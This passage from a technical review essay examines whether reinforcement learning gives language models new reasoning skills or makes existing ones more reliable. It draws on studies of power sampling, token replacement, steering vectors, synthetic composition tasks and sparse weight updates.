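Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. A language model grouped the answers by "route", the main idea behind a solution regardless of its notation or wording. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, the base model's answers used three routes, and all 16 of the trained model's answers used one of these, a binary search.

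However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In another programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers searched sorted lists. Not all of these routes can be counted as new, because a route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some routes missing from the first. The trained model clearly takes some routes more often than the base model does, but 16 answers are too few to show whether the base model takes those routes rarely or never.

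### Sharpening the base model's preferences

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers more likely, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a chosen power, in their case 4, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

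Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time and ignores what comes later. The difference shows up in a small example, adapted from one of theirs. A model can write only three answers, each two letters long: "ab" with a probability of 44%, and "ba" and "bb" with 28% each. With a power of 2, the two methods weigh the first letter like this:

| First letter | Low temperature | Power sampling |
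|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44² = 0.194, or 38% | 0.44² = 0.194, or 55% |
| b | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314, or 62% | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, or 45% |

Low-temperature sampling favours "b" because the answers that start with it have more total probability, while power sampling favours "a" because it leads to the single likeliest answer. In a maths problem, "b" might be an opening that leaves many mediocre ways to continue, and "a" an opening that leads to one good solution.

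No computer can apply the formula to every possible long answer, so Karan and Du approximate it by rewriting. The base model writes 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and usually keeps the version to which the model gives a higher probability. It sometimes keeps the less likely version to avoid getting stuck. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens. In their maths tests, this method took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and used no answer checker.

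Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, achieving about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the model scored 57.3% with power sampling and 53.7% after reinforcement learning, although that training had used only maths. Power sampling beat reinforcement learning by the largest margin on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but reinforcement learning had raised that model's MATH-500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and had lowered its HumanEval score.

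*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested the method on harder problems, with less success. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% and 13.8% with power sampling. It scored 16.7% and 13.3% when it took the most likely token each time, and its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning scored about 23% on both. Power sampling therefore recovered none of the gain beyond what the simpler method gave. It also nearly doubled the share of answers that got stuck in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Methods that favour predictable text risk this because a sentence that has already appeared several times is very easy to predict.

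On MATH-500, the same researchers found that power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain for three pairs of models, much less than Karan and Du's results suggest. Part of the difference arises because the later study measured the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already brings some of the benefit.

### Borrowing the trained model's timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the more specific idea that a base model can already check a result, set a subgoal or abandon a failing approach, and that training teaches it when to do each.

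They first looked for such steps in the reasoning model's own text. They recorded the model's average internal state for each sentence, then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such states down into a limited number of recurring features. This gave 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step for each model. They then trained a steering vector for each category, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal state.

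In the combined system, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. When both predict the same next token, the system writes it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's internal state shows which category of step it is about to take, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model, which then generates the token.

For four models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a Qwen2.5 base model, this recovered an average of 76% of the gain across three maths benchmarks, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models it recovered 11%, despite steering more often. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation brings in solutions from outside, while reinforcement learning mostly uses those the base model already has. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead have been worse at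 finding good vectors for the distilled models.

The 76% is an average, and the share of the gain recovered varied widely between benchmarks. With the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning, the system recovered about 90% of the gain on GSM8K, but only 49% to 60% on the two harder benchmarks. At 32 billion weights, for instance, the system raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 61% to 82%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 96%.

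The reasoning model chooses the category as well as the timing, and the vectors were trained on its next-token choices. When Venhoff and colleagues picked categories at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%, and with random vectors the system did worse than the plain base model. Half of the gain on harder problems remains unexplained, and the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from better timing that the vectors can't express or from something the base model couldn't do.

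### Replacing 4% of the tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes an even more direct experiment. At each position, a program compares the most likely next token from Qwen3-4B-Base with the one from its RL-trained counterpart. If they match, the program samples the next token from the base model; otherwise, it uses the trained model's most likely token. The models' most likely tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

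On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model solved 10.0% at the first attempt and the trained model solved 19.3%. With the replacements, the base model solved 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The experiment worked about as well on MATH-500 for a larger Qwen model and for Llama 3.2 3B.

All the mixed answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with this word alone raised its score to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain, because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Forcing "Okay" on Olmo 3 7B had a much larger effect, enough to match reinforcement learning on the easier MATH-500.

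The remaining replacements added another 5.2 points, more than the opening did. To check whether it was enough to stop sampling at random in those places, the researchers used the base model's own most likely token instead. This gave 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the particular tokens the trained model chose.

Few of these tokens look like reasoning. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings and pauses such as "Wait". In one answer, the model had just added 404 and 405 when a replacement "Wait" led it to check whether it had counted anything twice. But when the researchers forced "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, its score fell to 4.5%. A pause to check seems to help only in the right place, which simple rules can't identify.

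The 4% figure understates the change, as token counts did for refusals, because a single replacement can change everything after it. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Replacing 4% of those tokens means about 250 replacements per answer. If the base model had a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each of those points, only about 8% of its answers would avoid one. The base model writes the other 96% of tokens, but it is continuing text that the trained model has repeatedly changed.

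The experiment complicates the findings on coverage as well. These are the shares of the 120 problems solved within a given number of attempts:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture keeps nearly all of the first-attempt gain and solves more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts. The mixture's lead over the base model at 256 attempts might be due to chance, because the confidence interval just includes zero. Still, the result suggests that the useful decisions a model learns through reinforcement learning can be separated from the loss of variety that usually comes with them. If so, the trained model's coverage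 is a poor measure of how much those decisions help.

### Twenty-nine repaired problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it took the most likely token each time, and got right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 before reinforcement learning.

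This is clear evidence that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the problems were not a hard test. Before training, the model solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved 60% of them within four attempts. Problems near the limit of what a model can do would better test whether training moves that limit.

The study also followed changes inside a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, over 600 training steps. The researchers trained a single sparse autoencoder on internal states from 13 points in training so that they could track the same features throughout. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share that was correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%,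 which is within the margin of error.

Adding the growing features to the untrained model's internal state had about the same effect as the training. Du and colleagues conclude that this recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but it mostly recovers the answer format. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of answers that were correct in any format reached 40.8%. So the model did get better at solving problems, but more slowly than its answer format changed.

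They also found features the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But artificially activating the arithmetic features in the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. As each model writes an answer, these features stay active in the trained model but fade in the untrained one. The benefit may therefore depend on keeping a calculation going over many steps, which activating the features by a fixed amount can't reproduce.

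On GSM8K, worked examples in the prompt raised a model's score from 39.6% to 74.8% without reinforcement learning, almost matching the 76.0% it reached with it. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Power sampling, forced openings and steering of the larger models also recover much of the gain on easy problems and less on hard ones. Results on easy benchmarks therefore exaggerate how much of the gain from reinforcement learning these simpler methods can achieve.

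### Random rewards and the reliance on Qwen

In 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues) reported that some Qwen models became better at maths even when the training rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from habits that the models already had and that training happened to strengthen. This result is among the clearest signs that a model can score higher after reinforcement learning without having learned any mathematics.

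This also weakens the evidence from other studies that rely on Qwen. If almost any training improves a model's maths, a forced opening or a few steering vectors may well do so too, and the results might reflect how Alibaba trained Qwen more than the effects of reinforcement learning. In the steering study, all four models trained purely by reinforcement learning were based on Qwen2.5. Du and colleagues used only Qwen models, as did the AIME part of the token-replacement study. The adapter study also got its result with 13 trained numbers on Qwen, while Llama needed many more.

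The finding that reinforcement learning mainly raises the frequency of existing solutions probably holds beyond Qwen, at least for short training on maths, though the exact percentages probably don't. Yue and colleagues also found the crossing curves in Llama 3.1 8B, and token replacement recovered 86.5% of the gain for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500. However, the coverage results for Gemma sometimes contradicted those for Qwen. A study of a Qwen model is more convincing if it includes a version trained on random rewards, because only the improvement beyond that version can be due to feedback about correct answers.

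### Small open models and frontier systems

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights and from fairly short training on problems with a single correct answer. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. The leading companies train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning, on tasks that include long programming projects and the use of tools. They don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't test which problems those versions could already solve in 1,000 attempts.

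Some of the findings should carry over to larger models. Under GRPO, a model of any size learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Yue and colleagues also found crossing curves in the largest models they tested. But a large base model can already solve more problems, so training has more successes to build on.

Longer training could also have effects that short experiments would miss. Once a model is reliable on moderately hard problems, it may start to solve a few harder ones, which then provide the reward that was missing before. If this happens often enough, the model could go well beyond anything its base version would produce in practice. Experiments with artificial tasks test this better than maths benchmarks do, because researchers know exactly what the base model has seen.

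The evidence on longer training is mixed. *ProRL* reported wider coverage, and Du and colleagues found slow improvements in problem solving, but coverage on new problems kept falling in a long training run by Yue and colleagues. Those runs differed in the number and variety of problems, which may matter as much as the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported steady gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark, which rose by about the same amount each time the number of reinforcement-learning steps was multiplied by a given factor. When Cheng and colleagues extended their own two runs to nearly twice the computation, the maths-only run kept improving at about the predicted rate, but the run on maths and code levelled off. None of these scores measures coverage, so even a long, steady rise doesn't show whether a model has gained new solutions or become more reliable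 with old ones.

As with Olmo 3, a recent "base model" may have been trained on plenty of reasoning before any reinforcement learning. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model from the American company Zyphra. Its developers included long reasoning traces in every phase of pretraining, and these made up most of the data in mid-training. They then applied reinforcement learning in four stages, one of which covered 400 kinds of task. Any reasoning ability the model had before those stages may therefore have come partly from the stronger models that generated the traces.

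The difference between reach and frequency matters less in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. With 95% reliability per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Reinforcement learning could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new step. For systems that work on their own for hours, a large enough increase in how often they get each step right therefore changes which tasks they can complete in practice.

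## Controlled experiments on when training creates new skills

Claims that reinforcement learning has taught a model something new are hard to test, because researchers rarely know what the model could do beforehand. Pretraining data runs to trillions of tokens, and most developers don't publish it. A method that seems to appear during reinforcement learning may come from a textbook in that data, or the base model may already use it once in 50,000 attempts. Even Olmo 3's published data is too large for anyone to list the reasoning methods it contains.

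With artificial tasks, researchers invent the rules, choose which problems the model sees at each stage, and use a program to check every step of its answers. Some train a small model from scratch on only these problems. Others teach the rules to an existing model, which is closer to normal practice but leaves some doubt about what the model already knew about combining rules.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

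In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-weight models on word problems like those in school maths. A program generated each problem from a network of linked quantities, so the researchers could set the exact number of arithmetic operations and present the same calculation as a story about a zoo, some schools or a film festival.

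In one problem, Westhaven City has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools, for a total of 8. Evervale City has 22 schools. Its medical schools number twice Westhaven's total, and it has two more elementary schools than high schools. If x is the number of high schools in Evervale, the model has to derive x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x is 2.

Pretraining covered 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards, the base model could solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every necessary step was right, so lucky guesses did not inflate the scores.

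The researchers then trained copies of this model with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from one range of difficulty. Training on any of the ranges raised first-attempt accuracy on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but never raised pass@128 on them. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on problems in that range and on those with 15 to 20, with gains of up to 42%. When the training problems were easier (7 to 10 operations) or much harder (17 to 20), the rewards soon stopped rising.

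The result on problems with 15 to 20 operations is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do. The base model almost never solved these problems, and the successful training run didn't include any. The model sometimes solved slightly easier problems, so it could earn rewards on those, and what it learned carried over to longer ones. It already knew each arithmetic operation, so the new skill was keeping a longer calculation in order.

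Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from the hardest problems in its range. Reinforcement learning helped most when these problems made up 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share, the base model started out better and reinforcement learning added less. A small gain from reinforcement learning can therefore mean that the model had already learned most of the skill in pretraining.

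### Exposure to a new setting

In another experiment, pretraining included problems of every length about a zoo, but any problems about schools had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skill at long calculations to them. When they made up 1%, it did much better on them, even on those with 20 operations.

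Here, 1% is still about 100 million tokens, and it is not a general threshold. It was enough only because reinforcement learning included plenty of school problems. When these made up 1% or less of reinforcement learning too, the model barely improved on them, whereas a share of about 10% raised pass@128 by more than 76 points. The share needed in pretraining also depended on the kind of example. When pretraining included school problems of every length, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if reinforcement learning used none.

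The same study compared ways to split a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mid-training probably saves many failed attempts by showing the model complete solutions it would otherwise have to find itself. But with budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion training tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training seems to make reinforcement learning more efficient here, but the model could do without it given enough attempts.

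### Learning shortcuts in a rewrite grammar

Word problems make it hard to see whether a model has changed its method or just makes fewer mistakes. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used a simpler task in which a model replaces groups of letters according to fixed rules. Three of the rules are that "nd" can become "q", "iq" can become "s" and "qs" can become "a". To reduce the word "ndiq" to the letter "a", the model can write

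ndiq → qiq → qs → a

A small model learned the rules in pretraining from random chains of such steps, running in both directions. During reinforcement learning, it then received a word and a target letter, and a reward if it ended on that letter in the right format. The model could write only 256 tokens, so the step-by-step solution fitted only at the easiest of five levels.

A model can save space by combining steps. It could go straight from "qiq" to "a", which merges two consecutive steps, or from "ndiq" to "qs", which makes two independent replacements at once. The pretraining data contained neither kind of shortcut. A model might also take an invalid shortcut, such as replacing "iq" with "a", which no sequence of rules allows. The reward didn't check for this, but the researchers could, because they knew every rule.

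With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems. It solved 10 of the 16 at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third, and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Early in training, it mostly used single steps. Merged steps became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. By the end, most merged steps were ones it had found earlier, so it had built up a stock of methods rather than relying on a lucky find each time.

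The base model's zero score at the hardest levels is partly due to the token limit. These problems use the same rules as the easy ones and differ only in length, so the base model might solve some of them with a higher limit. But it also failed 6 of the 16 problems that fit within the limit, so length was not its only difficulty. Reinforcement learning gave the model a shorter way to solve problems whose individual steps it already knew.

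Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model makes several attempts and then learns to imitate the successful ones. The model trained this way improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The difference comes from what each method does with failures. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and two succeed. An invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and in both failures. GRPO's push for or against the shortcut is proportional to

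(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it) = 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2

so the shortcut becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies both successes in full, including the one with the invalid shortcut.

Pretraining also affected which shortcuts the model could learn. The model rarely developed them if its pretraining chains seldom had several reductions in a row. A control model saw about as many reductions as one that did learn shortcuts, but more of them were isolated. It did little better than models that had seen far fewer reductions. Learning shortcuts therefore took practice in applying the rules one after another, as well as knowledge of the rules.

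The researchers repeated the test on the post-trained model Qwen3-4B. The model had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens, with unfamiliar symbols for operations such as AND and OR. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it what the symbols meant and how to remove one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose full solution fitted within the limit, but very few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps.

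The model had learned shortcuts for removing parts of a circuit that always have the same value. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also applied a similar shortcut that training had never required. It never used the rule that "(X and Y) or X" is the same as "X" in 11 chances to do so. That rule needs a different kind of argument, so the model seems to have generalised only to shortcuts closely related to the ones it had learned.

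### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a similar study with a larger model and a task closer to programming. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, if f removes repeated neighbouring letters and g reverses the string, then f("hello") is "helo" and g(f("hello")) is "oleh". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model had to remember what each one did.

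Reinforcement learning then used some of the functions, and the tests used combinations of the others. These are the approximate first-attempt scores:

| Training after learning the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

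A model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, up from 1%. On three-function problems, most errors by the models in the first two rows came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored any functions, and most of its remaining errors were in working out a single function, so it had evidently learned how to combine them.

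The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that already had the basic skills for Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles before learning to combine string functions and 35% afterwards. A model without those basic skills failed completely.

Yuan and colleagues interpret the trained model's growing lead with more attempts as evidence of a new skill. On five-function problems, the lead rose from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. As with the BoxNet result, however, this could come from raising very low success rates. Llama's earlier training had also included a great deal of program code that applies one function to the result of another. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether training created a new ability to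 combine functions or strengthened an old one.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result with a smaller Qwen model and an unfamiliar form of arithmetic. The model could solve the separate types of problem, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved it only if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. The model also never invented a new method. Some models learned to solve problems both forwards from the start and backwards from the result. Reinforcement learning then taught them which method suited which problem, raising their accuracy to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

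These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the easiest combinations, and their model probably solved some of them from the start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more, where a model that had never seen a chain may have had no successful attempts to learn from.

### Mastery of every part without any reward

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tests this explanation. Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two things to measure beforehand: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each necessary skill separately. Together they give three regimes:

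| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate skills | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model finds them sometimes | Reliable | Reinforcement learning makes them frequent |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Reinforcement learning works if a few attempts succeed; otherwise the model needs examples of combined skills |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one is weak or missing | The model first needs training in the missing skill |

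To test each skill separately, a researcher gives the model the correct result of the previous step and tells it which operation comes next. The score is the lowest success rate among the steps, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail. If a model finds complete solutions but fails these tests, Qu suspects that the tests are wrong or that the model is using another method.

Qu's own experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so that 48210 becomes 82104. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so that 82104 becomes 12104. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Some copies then saw 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations before reinforcement learning:

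| Model | Combined examples | First-attempt score before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |

The model in the top row knew every part of the solution but learned nothing, because it never combined the parts correctly during training and so never received a reward. The same happened with a second Qwen model. Gemma also scored zero on the test beforehand, but the logs later showed that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. Whether reinforcement learning works therefore depends on whether the model sometimes solves the training problems, which a separate test may not reveal.

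The other measure, performance on separate skills, has less support. Qu also trained models on only the first operation and then on 300 examples of combinations. These models almost always failed when asked to perform the second operation alone, which should put them in the acquisition-limited regime. Yet they used it correctly in some full solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their scores from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing skills separately predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. Such tests may still help explain why a model is failing and what kind of examples it needs.

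### Whether the results settle the dispute

These experiments explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Yue and colleagues mostly tested maths and programming, which are common in base models' training data, while *ProRL* found its clearest gains on puzzles that the base model could hardly solve. Zhang and colleagues produced both patterns from a single base model by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

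The two sides can agree on these results and still disagree about whether they show new skills. Every model that improved had already learned the necessary rules or operations in earlier training, so a sceptic can say that reinforcement learning only rearranged them. Others can reply that a procedure the model had never used before is a new skill, just as a proof can be new even if every step is familiar.

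The same change can sometimes be described both as amplifying existing skills and as creating a new one. Training may make each step of a long task more reliable, as in the earlier example with 20 steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues regard the improvement in each step as amplification, but the resulting ability to complete the whole task as new.

More reliable individual steps can't explain everything, however. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on single functions, which it then applied correctly about 90% of the time. If applying each function correctly were enough, the model would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems (0.9²), but it solved fewer than 25%. It hadn't learned how to combine functions, and did so only by training on problems that required it.

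In more realistic tasks too, models seem to need separate training to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks.

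### From artificial tasks to large models

Zhang and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and were never trained on ordinary text. The paper's numbers, such as the 1% exposure or the 11 to 14 operations, depend on this set-up and shouldn't be applied to a commercial model, but the need for at least some successful attempts still applies.

Some evidence suggests that larger models can also learn new combinations. Besides the circuit test on Qwen3-4B, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a version of the same model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model's success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on combinations of features absent from its training, such as a moving box with gravity. The rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding paths that repeat perfectly.

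Even within one task, some combinations are harder to learn than others, and the number of steps alone is a poor guide to which. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers and build expressions of shapes they had not practised. They learned balanced shapes such as (a + b) × (c + d) first, and kept having trouble with ones that nest to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

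Qu's regimes are much harder to apply to real work. A string problem has a known list of parts, but nobody has such a list for proving a theorem or repairing a large program, and these tasks may be solved in many ways. Developers can still count how often a model succeeds on its training problems, which is the more useful of Qu's two measures.

Artificial tasks may also make reinforcement learning look more limited than it is. The researchers chose the meaning of func_16 arbitrarily, so a model that never learned it can't work it out by reasoning. In mathematics, a model can often derive a missing method from others it knows, or find it by trying small cases. A large model also knows far more methods, so it has many more combinations to discover. A model's failure to learn a missing rule in an artificial task is therefore weak evidence about what it could work out in a subject where the rules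 are connected.

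## What changes in the weights and internal states

The studies discussed so far compared what models write before and after training. When developers release both versions of a model, researchers can also compare their weights, which stay fixed once training ends, or their internal states, which the network computes again for each text.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Training had visibly altered only about 5% to 30% of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights looked unchanged. By comparison, only 6% to 15% of weights looked unchanged after supervised fine-tuning.

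The altered weights were spread across nearly every weight matrix, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a matrix. An update can have full rank while changing very few weights. In a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, changing one weight in each row and column, or 0.025% of the total, is enough. A LoRA adapter changes practically every weight in a matrix, but only along a few directions.

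Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs with all the other weights frozen. The resulting models had nearly the same weights as those from the original runs and scored slightly higher on average. Training evidently didn't need to change the frozen weights, although the researchers only knew which ones to freeze because they had already trained the full model.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, show that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost when the weight is rounded. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one training step moves a weight by about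 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy in which these small changes add up, but the model runs on the rounded version.

In one set of reinforcement learning experiments, about 99% of the weights received a signal to change at each step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same after rounding. Over a whole run, more of the changes become large enough to alter the stored values. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely in 32 bits, the changes were no longer sparse. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to adjust nearly all the weights, mostly by amounts too small to survive rounding.

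The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how small a difference counts as no change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference up to 0.00001, which is 2% of a weight of 0.0005. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scaled the threshold to the size of each weight, and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. For DeepScaleR, a small maths model, they found 53.8% unchanged. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fixed threshold and found 77.4% for the same model.

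Longer training alters more weights. In two models from the unusually long *ProRL* runs, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found only 36% to 38% of the weights unchanged. SFT can also make sparse updates. In a comparison by Wu, Li and colleagues, one SFT model had 60% of its weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning usually alters fewer weights than SFT, but part of the difference may come from its lower learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable when they raised the learning rate much above its usual value.

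### Where the updates go

Rounding hides small changes, but it doesn't explain why some parts of a model change more than others. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, two of these models typically shared about 58% of their altered weights, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance.

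A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another and amplifies some input patterns much more than others. Its principal directions are the patterns it amplifies most. Reinforcement learning left these directions and their strengths almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them and changed their strengths noticeably. Reinforcement learning also altered the weights that contribute most to the principal directions less often than expected by chance. It altered small weights more often than expected by chance, partly because a small weight needs only a small change for its stored value to change.

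Researchers tested whether the pretrained network determines where updates go by rotating the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs. The overlap between updates from different training runs fell to chance level in those layers but stayed high in the others. The location of the updates therefore depends on how pretraining arranged the weights.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to avoid the principal directions, but the 13-number adapters described earlier act along the strongest directions of each matrix and still improved maths scores. Two runs can also change many of the same weights in almost unrelated directions. Wu, Li and colleagues found that the updates from separate reinforcement-learning runs were nearly orthogonal. Merging the weights of two such models lowered their accuracy on GSM8K, while merging two SFT models raised it. Many different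 weight changes can apparently produce similar gains in maths.

The number of altered weights is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning at the same learning rate. Discarding a random part of the SFT update made little difference to performance, so many of its weight changes were unnecessary. Discarding part of the reinforcement-learning update clearly reduced performance.

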